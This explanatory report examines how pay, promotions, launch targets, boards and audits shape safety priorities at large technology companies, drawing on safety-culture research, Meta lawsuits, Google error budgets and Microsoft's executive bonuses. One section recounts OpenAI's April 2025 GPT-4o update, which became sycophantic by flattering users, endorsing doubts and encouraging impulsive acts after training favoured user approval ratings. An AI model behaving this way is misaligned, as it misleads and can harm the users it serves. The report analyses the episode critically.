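# What would make large technology companies put safety first voluntarily: pay, reporting lines, boards, audits and the evidence that they work

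## What voluntary safety means and how to tell whether a company's priorities have changed

Large technology companies make products that billions of people use, and some of those products can do serious harm. A flaw in widely used software can expose hospitals to extortion, and an AI model can help someone break into a computer network. Laws deal with part of the problem, and the rest depends on what the companies choose to do, which depends in turn on whom they promote, what they pay for and who has the right to say no.

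Safety here means preventing a company's products or research from seriously harming users or outsiders. It includes preventing security failures that cause such harm. It does not include preventing injuries to the company's own staff, which is what safety usually means in a warehouse.

An action is voluntary if no law, court or regulator currently requires it. A company therefore still acts voluntarily when it responds to customers who threaten to leave or to a bill that a legislature is drafting. What counts as voluntary can change as new laws take effect. According to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to guide, most AI risk management was still voluntary in February 2026, but a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into legal requirements. During 2025, 12 companies published or updated a safety framework,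 a policy on which AI risks the company tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a danger threshold.

Eight companies matter most for this report. Five are the established giants: Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Apple, Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) and Microsoft. The other three are the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Several of the giants also build frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time.

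### Who decides what

The board of directors has formal authority to appoint and dismiss the chief executive, approve the largest commitments and oversee risk. But most directors work part-time and learn about the company largely from the managers they oversee. The chief executive sets goals, divides up money, staff and computing power, and settles disputes that teams cannot settle themselves. Product teams build and release products, and their managers tend to judge them on launches, users and revenue. Safety teams test products, design safeguards and give advice, but their authority to do more than advise varies a great deal.

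A safety team's influence depends mostly on its reporting line and its stop authority. Its reporting line is the chain of managers it answers to, who set its budget and judge its work. Stop authority is the recognised power of a person or body to delay or block a product, a release or a training run. Even a large, expert safety team may have no stop authority and answer to the executive whose product it is testing. That executive has a launch date to meet and can treat the team's findings as advice.

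An AI model goes from research to release in roughly five stages. Researchers first try out ideas on small models. The company then commits to a large training run. Staff collect and clean the data for it, and the run can tie up much of the company's computing power for weeks or months. Staff, and sometimes outsiders, evaluate the finished model, partly by trying to make it do harmful things. Managers use the results to decide whether to launch, to whom and with what safeguards. After the launch, teams monitor how people use the model, deal with incidents and apply what they learn to the next version. Ordinary software follows a similar path, with coding in place of training and much more frequent releases.

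Objections get more expensive along the way. A worry about the training data costs little before the run starts, while the same worry a week before launch may cost the company its date. And good test results do not settle the matter. As Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, point out, accidents can happen when every component works as specified, because harm also comes from the way components, people and incentives interact. (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy.)

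### Four ideas from safety research

A safety culture is the shared habits and expectations that determine how people in an organisation act when safety conflicts with other goals. Most of what researchers know about it comes from aviation, nuclear power, medicine and spaceflight.

Edgar Schein explained why a company's own description of its culture is poor evidence. *The Three Levels of Culture* (Schein, 2010) distinguishes what any visitor can see (offices, charters, organisation charts, published lists of values), the values people profess, and the assumptions they work by but hardly notice. The values people profess can differ widely from the ones they work by. Schein studied an electric utility, which he called Alpha Power to keep it anonymous. Any employee there who saw something unsafe had to pull out a "time-out" card, which stopped the job until an expert came to look. In strategy+business'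 *A Corporate Climate of Mutual Help*, Schein said some employees expected their supervisor to give them worse jobs if they pulled the card too often.

The sociologist Ron Westrum classifies organisations by how they handle bad news. In a pathological organisation, people hoard information for use in power struggles and suppress signs of trouble. In a bureaucratic one, news goes through the proper channels and often doesn't leave the department. In a generative one, people get it to whoever needs it, because their leaders care most about the mission. Sturdy Memorial Hospital in Massachusetts acted like a generative organisation in 1999, after a urologist noticed two patients with cancer whose biopsies had come back clear. The hospital rechecked 279 prostate biopsies, found 20 wrong diagnoses, announced an outside review of about 6,000 more biopsies and wrote 88,000 letters to patients. By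 its own account, it lost no measurable business as a result, so the case is encouraging but not a very severe test of its priorities.

James Reason, a psychologist at Manchester, thought people report trouble when they trust the organisation to punish fairly. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) cites a finding that about 90 per cent of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were blameless, so a company that punishes every lapse mostly punishes the wrong people and teaches the others to keep quiet. A blanket amnesty fails too, because staff know who the habitual rule-breakers are. *Achieving a safe culture* (Reason, 1998) retells two scenarios from the safety consultant David Marx, in which a technician misses a crack in a fuselage at night. The first technician used a work stand and bright lights, while the second walked under the aircraft with a flashlight to save effort. Reason adds a third,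 who also used a flashlight, but only because the stand was broken, there were no strong lights and the plane was about to leave. Only the second technician deserves discipline, and Reason holds the company responsible in the third case.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA launched the shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol had advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle lifted off at 36°F, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts. All seven crew members died. Vaughan looked for misconduct but found that people had followed their own procedures. Engineers and managers had seen damage to the rubber seals on earlier flights, but the shuttle had come home each time, and they gradually came to treat the damage as normal. In *System Effects*,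 Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. Seventeen years later the same thing happened with foam falling off the fuel tank. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) records that foam had come off one part of the tank on 10 per cent of the flights for which there was visible evidence, before a piece of it destroyed the shuttle Columbia. The equivalent in a software company is a known flaw that staff come to accept because it has not yet hurt anyone.

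The evidence that any of this reduces accidents is weaker than the popularity of these ideas suggests. Westrum concedes that proof is scarce in medicine. A 1986 study tied cooperation in intensive care units to lower mortality, but a follow-up did not confirm the result. When Amy Edmondson compared eight hospital departments, the one with the most reported errors had about ten times as many as the one with the fewest. The high counts came from departments whose supervisors encouraged openness, probably because their nurses hid fewer errors. Ranking the departments' safety by reported errors could therefore easily have put them in the wrong order, with safer departments below more dangerous ones.

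Reason and Schein agree that managers can change what people do more easily than what they believe, and that belief often follows. Alpha Power ordered its electrical workers to report and clean up every oil spill. Some quit, but about five years later those who had stayed told Schein that it was the right thing to do. Regulators were pressuring Alpha at the time, so this example is at best half voluntary.

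### What culture cannot do by itself

Morton Thiokol's engineers objected to launching Challenger, but the launch went ahead. Kroll and colleagues, who work at Google, the Naval Postgraduate School and two American universities, use the case to show the limits of a culture of open dissent. They argue that culture makes safe action legitimate, so that a junior pilot can override a senior one or an engineer can refuse to go on. Whether the refusal holds depends on who has authority, what the organisation rewards and, above all, whether its leaders agreed beforehand to treat such a concern as decisive. Otherwise staff have to argue each case afresh, usually against a deadline. An official critic does not help much if that person lacks independence, information, protection from retaliation or influence over the decision. Incentives generally work against safety, as economists' multitask theory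 would predict, because people neglect whatever does not affect their pay.

The best example in the paper comes from the technology industry itself. Google and other large platforms practise site reliability engineering, in which leaders decide in advance how much downtime a service may have. Once a service has used up this "error budget", the company delays new features. Executives can usually override the rule, but the practice deliberately makes overrides difficult and requires a written post-mortem after each one. These companies have therefore shown for years that they can bind themselves. But downtime costs the company its own money, while many safety failures cost other people money. Kroll and colleagues conclude that where safety conflicts with both a firm's short-term and long-term interests, the constraint has to come from outside, for example through regulation.

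That conclusion may well be right, but accident histories are a skewed sample, because nobody holds an inquiry into a company that avoided a disaster by limiting its own choices.

David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, puts more weight on culture, because audits and standards turn into box-ticking where nobody cares about their purpose. But he thinks a safety culture is harder to build in AI than in aviation or nuclear power, for several reasons. A safety culture usually needs agreement about the risks, which the AI field lacks. People stay careful when they face the danger daily or would suffer from a failure themselves, whereas most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on others. Other industries use checklists and drills to keep people careful, but these suit present, familiar hazards. AI developers inherited their norms from academia, where few researchers consider the risks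 of their work, and from start-ups, which prize speed. They also do not hire for safety-mindedness. Airlines and nuclear operators understand that everything stops for a safety problem, but Manheim thinks AI companies do not put safety ahead of profit in that way.

Some of these contrasts are smaller than they look. Distance from danger is an old problem in nuclear power too. Reason partly blames it for Chernobyl, where a plant manager described a nuclear power station as just a big samovar. Some harms from AI are also already happening, since Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence of attackers using AI tools in real cyberattacks. The lack of agreement about risks is a harder problem, because staff will not rehearse seriously for an accident they do not believe could happen. Kroll and colleagues, for example, reject talk of existential risk from future AI as a distraction, while AI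 companies wrote their safety frameworks largely with catastrophic risks in mind.

### Four tests of a real shift

Safety often has a price. Reason quotes estimates from oil exploration in which very low-risk projects return 8 per cent or less, moderate-risk ones about 12 and high-risk ones up to 15. A shift in priorities means that a company accepts a real cost of this kind, in time, money or sales, and goes on accepting it under pressure. Four sorts of event count as evidence:

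1. The company delayed or withheld a release at a cost. Products slip for all sorts of reasons, and it is easy to describe an ordinary slip afterwards as caution. So there should be a safety reason on record from the time, and a visible loss, such as a missed date or a rival who got to market first.
2. Money, staff or computing power moved to safety from something else. A safety team that doubles while the company triples has lost ground. A promised budget does not count until the team can spend it.
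3. Someone used a power against management's wishes. A director, safety chief or auditor blocked something the chief executive wanted, and the block held. A power that nobody has ever used may be real, but there is no way to know.
4. The change outlasted pressure. The pressure might be falling sales, a competitor's launch, a new chief executive, or just several quiet years in which the precautions came to look unnecessary.

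New policies, committees and job titles pass none of these tests on their own, as NASA's experience shows. After Challenger, a presidential commission told the agency to set up an independent safety office with its own funding and direct authority over every safety body in the organisation. NASA set up the office, but Vaughan reports that it lacked the direct authority and that the safety offices at individual space centres drew their funds from the activities they oversaw. NASA also made real improvements, but these wore away, partly because of budget decisions in the White House and Congress. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that by 2003 the shuttle programme's safety staff were not speaking up about the foam.

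An office like that is one of the structures, along with charters and organisation charts, that Schein considered easy to observe but hard to interpret. A company can create one without stopping a product or cutting another team's budget, and can quietly weaken it later. Kroll and colleagues call the general pattern symbolic compliance. A written threshold still helps an engineer who wants to delay a launch, and error budgets work because leaders committed themselves in advance. A policy becomes evidence that priorities have changed when it first blocks something the company wants to do and the company sticks to it.

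The tests can miss a company that deals with hazards early, because it may seldom need a dramatic delay that outsiders would notice. A lack of such delays is therefore only weak evidence against a company. Delays that do occur are better evidence in its favour, but companies publicise the ones that flatter them, so court records, official inquiries and internal documents deserve more weight than announcements.

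## How targets, promotions and launch dates push safety aside

Most decisions that affect a product's safety never reach the board or the chief executive. Product teams make them during ordinary work, when they have to choose between running another test and keeping to the schedule. What the team has promised to deliver and what its members need for promotion can easily outweigh a published safety policy.

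### From a company goal to a launch date

In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT at OpenAI, told all staff that competition had never been so fierce. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, a summary of a New York Times investigation.

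Many technology companies choose a headline number of this kind, called a North Star metric, and give each team a smaller number that contributes to it. Suppose the team in charge of a chatbot's tone has to supply a fifth of the 5 per cent increase. Its manager divides the work into projects for the quarter, each with an owner and a release date. At the end of the quarter, the manager checks whether the number moved and writes the owner's review accordingly. After a few good reviews, the owner applies for promotion, and the best evidence for the application is a product that shipped on time and a number that went up.

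Safety can drop out at every step. The company's headline target does not include it, so no team gets a safety target. An engineer who spends a month testing for harmful behaviour has a month less to spend on the team's target. If the testing prevents harm, the engineer has nothing to show for it in a performance review. Finding a problem in the final week puts at risk a launch date that several colleagues' reviews depend on.

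The usual way of judging a change, the A/B test, makes the imbalance worse because it detects a small drop in use more easily than a rare harm. The company gives two groups of users different versions of a product and compares what they do. Say each group has 100,000 people, and a new safeguard lowers the share who come back every day from 50 to 49 per cent. That is 1,000 fewer daily users, far more than chance would explain. Now say the safeguard prevents a serious harm that would otherwise affect one user in a million each month. In a month-long test, the group without the safeguard would have about a 90 per cent chance of showing no case at all, so the test would almost certainly miss the benefit. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and at that size the same rate would mean 500 people harmed every month.

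The people in this chain can all be following procedure, like the NASA staff whom Vaughan studied, and none of them has to be careless or hostile to safety.

### What staff say about it

Companies usually call the work of preventing harm from AI products "responsible AI". The term also covers fairness, privacy and transparency, so studies of it are only partly about safety in the narrower sense used here. Most of these studies rely on interviews.

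Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people in 19 organisations, mostly in the United States, in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). Eleven did responsible AI work on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone rather than in a team. Most said no available metric captured what they achieved. Their employers mostly judged them on work that brought in revenue, and volunteers struggled to fit their efforts into performance reviews. Some translated the work into clicks or new users, but these measures suited it badly. Others argued that fixing a problem before launch costs less than fixing it afterwards, or asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, found out. That question was somewhat persuasive because catastrophic press coverage was the most common reason their organisations acted. By October 2020 some interviewees had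 left their employers.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes similar experiences in more detail. The researchers contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Many others declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. Interviewees described product teams as friendly, but senior managers had not given responsible AI staff the authority to require changes, so they had to win support again for each product. Dave (a pseudonym) found out who had influence on a team before presenting his results to it. Kate, another interviewee, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help make a better product.

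These tactics worked best early in a design. But teams often asked for advice after they had trained a model and were about to launch it, when any serious suggestion meant a delay. Executives had set the launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations, and a former engineer said that "no VP is willing to advocate for our team getting in the way". Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships the tactics depended on; an intern called James had three bosses in three months.

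James also said that to slow down some use of the product for safety's sake, his team had to show that the company would lose more money by doing nothing than by acting. The company made its money from engagement, meaning how much people use a product. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there, and the company's data systems made it hard to collect. The product stayed as it was when nobody could prove the financial cost of the harm.

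Product managers give a similar account. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), an interview and survey study, a manager called Jae says that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". Jae worried about AI products that nobody could audit, but also about safety reviewers who stop a launch without explaining how to proceed. A manager whose launch is stopped this way misses a promotion and learns to avoid the reviewers. Practitioners from several industries in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) also said that their employers rewarded speed and measurable results.

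These interviews cannot show how many launches would have gone differently under other incentives. They may also be skewed, because people with a grievance may be keener to talk and those with the worst stories may be afraid to. The accounts are more credible because safety staff and product managers, whose interests differ, describe the same incentives. The wider research also relies heavily on interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), five of whose nine authors work at Microsoft Research, reviewed 161 studies, of which 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. It found that staff know more about the risks than they used to and that companies have made responsible AI work more routine, but that training and organisational support still lag behind.

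### Meta and the time people spend

Meta's internal documents first drew wide attention in 2021, when The Wall Street Journal and then other newspapers reported that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health and body image, especially girls'. A group of state attorneys general investigated, and 29 states sued in 2023. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in August 2026.

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company's design work focused on how often and for how long people used its products, even when this was bad for them (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). He pointed out that the company earns nothing when people put the product down. A safeguard that persuades teenagers to log off at night would count as a failure on both measures. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended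 Meta's record on child safety. The jury was also due to hear from Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, but Meta settled in the second week, before anyone could ask him there who had approved or refused particular safety changes.

A separate case against Meta in New Mexico reached a verdict in March 2026. The jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million, according to a briefing by the New Mexico Department of Justice. Hendrix (2026) reports that in August the judge ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance by contributing to a mental health crisis among young people and by facilitating child sexual exploitation. The judge found that Meta had deliberately used endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommendations to hold users' attention, according to *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico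 court* (Volack and Zahn, 2026). He ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund for treatment and prevention, but refused the state's request to make it redesign its recommendation algorithms, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

These rulings support the charge that Meta built its products to maximise use at young people's expense. They did not require proof of which manager rejected which safeguard, so they provide less evidence than Béjar's testimony of how a proposal fails inside the company. His testimony is one former employee's view, though it fits what James said about a company in a similar business.

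The terms of Meta's settlement with the states show what the states thought was missing, though a settlement is not a finding of fact. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block from midnight to 6am, and bans on showing them like counts or cosmetic-surgery filters. Only a parent can lift the time limit or the night-time block. The agreement covers 51 attorneys general and still needed court approval when the states announced it. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if its main rivals adopt similar protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026).

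Over the decade, that is between $1.2 billion and $1.7 billion a year, or two to three days of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The time limits may hurt Meta more, since they directly reduce the use that Béjar said the company was trying to increase. But Meta accepted them to end a trial, so they are poor evidence of what it would do voluntarily. Before the trial, it had introduced separate teen accounts with tighter privacy and content settings, which some former employees and child-safety experts dismiss as cosmetic. The settlement does not resolve claims by individuals and school districts. The next federal school-district trial is due in January 2027, according to the campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026).

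### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the decision to launch in unusual detail.

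OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward agreement. The new score and other changes had each looked like an improvement individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

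OpenAI's automated tests of the finished model generally looked good, and users in the A/B test liked it. Employees told The New York Times that people preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times. OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. The company had researchers working on emotional reliance, but its launch process had no test for sycophancy.

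Before each release, experienced staff talk to the model at length in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Members of the Model Behavior team, who were responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off and did too much to keep the conversation going. The two accounts differ on how clearly they warned the company. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, while three employees told the newspaper that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both accounts say OpenAI launched HH with good numbers, despite a few people's unease.

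By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then changed its launch rules to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was indirect or a matter of judgement and the A/B results looked good. It added tests for sycophancy to the process and promised to announce even small updates. It also planned an early trial with volunteers for some releases.

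The rollback was quick and easy for OpenAI because the previous version was ready to use. Six months later the new priorities came under more pressure. In his October message, Turley also complained that the newer, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. The technology news site The Decoder reported that OpenAI tightened the safeguards on GPT-5, its newer model, that month but also brought back a warmer tone and a choice of personalities. The following February OpenAI retired GPT-4o over the protests of devoted users, who had already persuaded it to keep the model once. By then only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at perhaps 100,000 people. OpenAI accepted only a small loss by retiring it, and the October goal shows that daily use still mattered a great deal.

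### Changing the incentives

OpenAI's new rule can block a launch. This kind of remedy is the closest to the problem because it gives safety the same weight as the launch date, but it needs a clear threshold. When Ali's interviewees offered engineers tools for measuring fairness, the engineers asked whether they had to reach 80 per cent or 85, and often nobody could tell them. A list of blocking tests also protects only against what is on the list, as OpenAI discovered. Letting staff block a launch on judgement closes that gap, but they then have to argue for safety against a deadline, which a fixed threshold is meant to avoid. OpenAI's rule is mainly a promise so far, because there is little evidence that it has stopped a release.

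Companies could also give people credit towards promotion for preventing harm. A few of Rakova's interviewees said their employers had begun to reward staff for teaching colleagues about risks, or for taking career risks for the public good. Deciding what to count is difficult. A low number of incidents is a poor measure because it may only mean that people have stopped reporting them, as in Edmondson's hospital departments. It is safer to reward work a manager can see, such as finding a flaw before launch or designing a test that other teams adopt. Early in his career, Dave was advised to try something more ambitious, which was to get the chief executive to make ethics or fairness part of a North Star metric. These ideas are plausible, but the support for them comes from what staff say they want. None of these studies compared launch decisions before and after a company changed its promotion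 rules.

Error budgets, which Google introduced to set limits on a service's failures, have a longer record. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that a budget is needed because engineers who reduce risk are not building features that users can see.

A service that receives 1,000 requests a minute and aims to answer 99.9 per cent of them correctly over four weeks can fail on 40,320 of its 40.32 million requests and still meet that target. If small faults cause 0.03 per cent of requests to fail on a normal day, they account for about 12,100 failures over the four weeks. If the team then releases a faulty update, and a quarter of all requests fail for two hours before anyone withdraws it, that adds 250 failures a minute for 120 minutes, or 30,000. The total is about 42,100, nearly 1,800 more than the target allows.

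Under Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*, the team must now halt all releases except urgent fixes. It can wait for the bad two hours to drop out of the four-week window or make the service more reliable. Prevention is quicker: if the team cuts everyday failures from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent, the running total falls by 144 a day and new features can ship again after about 13 days. The policy also describes the freeze as permission to concentrate on reliability, not as a punishment, so an engineer who spends those two weeks on prevention is doing what the company asked for.

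The rule allows exceptions. Google Cloud works through a similar case, in which one outage uses 70 per cent of a 30-day budget and ordinary errors use up the rest. Releases may continue if the reliability engineers judge that kind of fault to be rare or under control, because the policy deliberately favours fast development. Google Cloud (2018) describes a freeze on features as a last resort, although it also names new releases as one of the main causes of outages at Google. Other companies have copied the idea, including GitLab, whose *Engineering Error Budgets* sets out its version. Error budgets are the best evidence that a technology company can tie its launches to a measure of failure, but most of that evidence comes from the companies' own manuals, which explain when a team should stop releasing but don't record how often teams have done so.

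Error budgets also suit outages better than most safety problems. A service fails thousands of times a month, and software counts every failure. Nobody could run an error budget for an AI model that helps someone make a weapon, because the acceptable number of failures is zero and the first one may be a disaster. OpenAI could not have run one for sycophancy in April 2025 either, because it was not yet measuring sycophancy before launch.

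Meta's settlement requires it to respond within six hours to 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content, which in effect allows up to 10 per cent of responses to be late. Meta could voluntarily stop Instagram's product teams from shipping features whenever late responses exceed that limit.

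## Tying executive pay to safety

Executives set product teams' goals, and the board sets executives' pay. If daily users and launch dates take priority over safety because companies pay people for them, one remedy is safety-linked pay, which depends on a safety measure or a judgement of safety performance. Microsoft has added security to its top executives' bonuses and publishes enough figures to show how much money is at stake.

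### From a measure to a bonus

American companies listed on a stock exchange describe their executives' pay in a proxy statement, which shareholders receive before the annual meeting. Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025) reports that Satya Nadella, the chief executive, had a target cash bonus of $7.5 million for the financial year that ended in June 2025. Seventy per cent of the bonus depended on revenue and operating income (profit before interest and tax), and the other 30 per cent depended on the directors' assessment of his "operational" performance.

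Microsoft's directors set a threshold of $112.31 billion for operating income, a target of $122.75 billion and a maximum of $138.70 billion. The published results fit a scale that pays 50 per cent of the target amount at the threshold, 100 per cent at the target and 200 per cent at the maximum, rising in a straight line between those points. Operating income was $128.84 billion, 38 per cent of the way from the target to the maximum, so this measure scored 138 per cent. Revenue was slightly under its target and scored 96 per cent. The financial part overall scored 117 per cent.

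The operational part has no such scale. The directors scored Nadella out of 200 in three categories, each weighted at 10 per cent. He got 140 for security, 160 for products, customers and stakeholders, and 155 for culture. Combined with the rest of the award, these scores gave a weighted total of 127.4 per cent of the target, so Microsoft paid him $9,555,000.

Directors can also use discretion to depart from the formula, and they can take pay back afterwards under a clawback policy. Microsoft's policy applies if the company has to restate its accounts or an executive commits misconduct. US stock exchanges have required clawbacks after restatements since 2023, so only the misconduct provision is voluntary. Under this policy, executives keep their bonuses if attackers break into Microsoft's systems but nobody has committed misconduct.

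### Why a strong reward can do harm

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why paying for results can backfire when a job has several parts. A bonus makes people work harder at whatever earns it but draws their effort away from everything else. If a company can easily measure sales but can barely measure safety, it may do best with a small sales bonus or none.

A manager on a flat salary might spend 20 hours a week on sales and 20 on safety because she takes pride in both. The more hours she spends on one, the less willing she is to work on the other. A sales bonus might raise her selling to 28 hours and cut her safety work to 16, and a much larger bonus might change the figures to 40 and 10. In both cases, the company loses one hour of safety work for every two extra hours of selling. It sees the gain in its sales figures within weeks but may not see the loss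 for years.

In the simplest version of Holmström and Milgrom's model, the best bonus for an extra hour's worth of sales is

b = (S − kF) / (1 + N)

where S is what an hour of selling is worth to the company, F is what an hour of safety work is worth to it, and k is the amount of safety work lost for each extra hour of selling, here one half. N is larger when sales depend more on luck and when the manager dislikes risk more, because she then has to be paid extra to accept an uncertain income. Say S is $100 and N is 0.25. If safety were worth nothing, the best bonus would be $80. If an hour of safety work is worth $150, it falls to $20, and at $200 it disappears.

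F includes only what safety is worth to the company, so it is too low when a failure mostly hurts other people. In that case, a company that follows the formula still pays its executives too much for sales.

In the model, a safety bonus can offset a sales bonus if the company can measure safety well. In the example, a safety bonus half the size of the smaller sales bonus brings the manager back to 20 hours of safety work while she still sells for 26. But if the company can only count the security flaws she closes, she has a reason to close many easy ones and leave the difficult one that an attacker will use. A larger bonus makes this worse. The theory therefore often implies that weakening the reward for growth is better than adding one for safety. This assumes that people will do some good work without a reward, so it is of little help with an executive who does not care about safety.

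The American bank Wells Fargo set its branch staff demanding targets for selling accounts and cards. In 2016 regulators fined it $185 million because staff might have opened about two million accounts without customers' permission. The bank then abolished product sales goals in its branches. The case is good evidence that strong sales incentives can cause harm, though the harm to customers here was financial. It is much weaker evidence that removing such incentives makes people careful, because regulators were watching the bank closely by then.

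### What security is worth to Microsoft's chief executive

In 2024 a US government review board reported on a 2023 attack in which hackers broke into Microsoft's email service. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told staff in *Prioritizing security above all else* to "Do security" when it conflicted with another priority, even if that delayed new features. He promised to base part of senior leaders' pay on progress towards the company's security plans, and to consider security in hiring and rewards for all staff. That August Microsoft made security a "core priority" in every employee's performance review.

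Microsoft added security to its executives' bonus formula in the financial year that began in July 2024, making room for it by merging two older operational categories. Financial measures still determined 70 per cent of the chief executive's bonus, the same share as in Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2024* (2024). Security therefore took its weight only from other operational goals, not from revenue or profit.

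Most of Nadella's pay is equity, meaning company shares or rights to them. His target pay for the year divides up as follows:

| Part of target pay | Amount | Share of total | What decides it |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Salary | $2.5 million | 4.2% | Fixed |
| Bonus: financial | $5.25 million | 8.75% | Revenue and operating income |
| Bonus: security | $0.75 million | 1.25% | Directors' score |
| Bonus: other operational | $1.5 million | 2.5% | Directors' scores |
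| Equity | $50 million | 83.3% | Revenue growth and shareholder returns |

Microsoft's *2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) names security as one of the company's three core priorities, along with quality and AI innovation, but security performance determines one-eightieth of the chief executive's target pay. His security score of 140 earned him $1.05 million, $300,000 more than a score of 100 would have. Depending on his score, he could have earned anywhere from nothing to $1.5 million.

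The share of pay tied to security is probably small for other executives too. Half of chief financial officer Amy Hood's bonus depends on operational performance. If security counts for a third of that half, as it does for Nadella, it determines about 1.8 per cent of her target pay.

Within the cash bonus alone, the security category is large enough to matter. Suppose Microsoft overhauls some old systems and this lowers operating income by $1 billion. Nadella's bonus would fall by about $165,000, and a 22-point rise in his security score would offset the loss. Directors could easily award that much for a serious overhaul.

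Nadella's share awards make giving up growth for security a much worse trade for him. The number of shares he receives depends on growth in four kinds of revenue. Azure and other cloud services, which include many of Microsoft's AI services, have a weight of 35 per cent. In the 2025 financial year their growth had to reach 29.23 per cent to meet the threshold and 36.76 per cent to meet the target, so each percentage point in that range added about 6.6 points to the cloud score. Each award runs for three years, and three overlap at any time. If all three had the same $50 million target, one percentage point less growth in cloud revenue would have cost Nadella about $1.2 million at the share price used for the 2025 award, which is more than he earned for security in the whole year.

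Microsoft then adjusts the number of shares based on how its total shareholder return (the rise in its share price plus dividends) compares with that of other large American companies. The adjustment can cut an award by a quarter or increase it by half. For the award that ended in June 2025, it raised the payout from 107.68 to 161.52 per cent of target.

Microsoft's recent history offers little support for the idea that paying executives in shares is enough to protect security. In theory, it could be, because a bad enough breach would drive away customers and lower the share price. But Coacci (2025) reports that Microsoft's shares doubled in the three years to October 2025, a period that included the attacks behind Nadella's memo. The shares might have risen further without the attacks, but an executive who held them throughout still made a large gain.

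Nadella did lose some money over security when he asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the 2024 financial year. It paid him $5.2 million, about half of what the formula would have given him. The cut was more than three times the maximum the security category can pay in a year. The directors' discretion therefore affected his pay much more than that category can, but they used it because he asked them to. His total pay still rose by more than 60 per cent from $48.5 million the year before, according to Pringle (2024), so it is hard to see the smaller bonus as a shift in priorities.

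The next year his pay reached $96.5 million, the most he had ever received. In the 2026 financial year it fell by about 6 per cent, to $90.6 million. *Microsoft says Stripe's Collison brings 'deep expertise in technology'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a report by The Information that a 5 per cent fall in revenue from Xbox content, mainly games and subscriptions, helped reduce the cash bonus.

The directors justified the 2025 security score of 140 mostly by describing effort. They said Microsoft had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on its security programme, made progress on all six parts of it and helped more than 700 rural hospitals. They did not publish a limit on breaches or a list of missed deadlines, so a shareholder cannot tell what would have earned Nadella a score of 90. However, security was the lowest of his three scores, which suggests that the directors did not give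 full marks to everything.

The best defence of the plan is that the directors now have to discuss security every year and publish a number, which matters more than the money. A $300,000 incentive will hardly change the behaviour of Nadella, who earns more than $90 million a year, and tying much more pay to such a loosely defined score would give executives more reason to dispute it. The performance reviews may matter more than the bonus plan, because a promotion matters far more to an engineer than $300,000 does to Nadella. The reviews would be good evidence if Microsoft could identify people who missed a promotion because they neglected security, or who won one after delaying a launch. None of this shows whether Microsoft's products became more secure.

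### Safety bonuses in other industries

Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. Eleven people died, nine of them Transocean staff, and oil poured into the sea for months. In its proxy statement the following spring, Transocean called 2010 "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". Safety made up a quarter of the formula for executives' cash bonuses, and the executives received about two-thirds of the available safety bonus. After a public outcry, they gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

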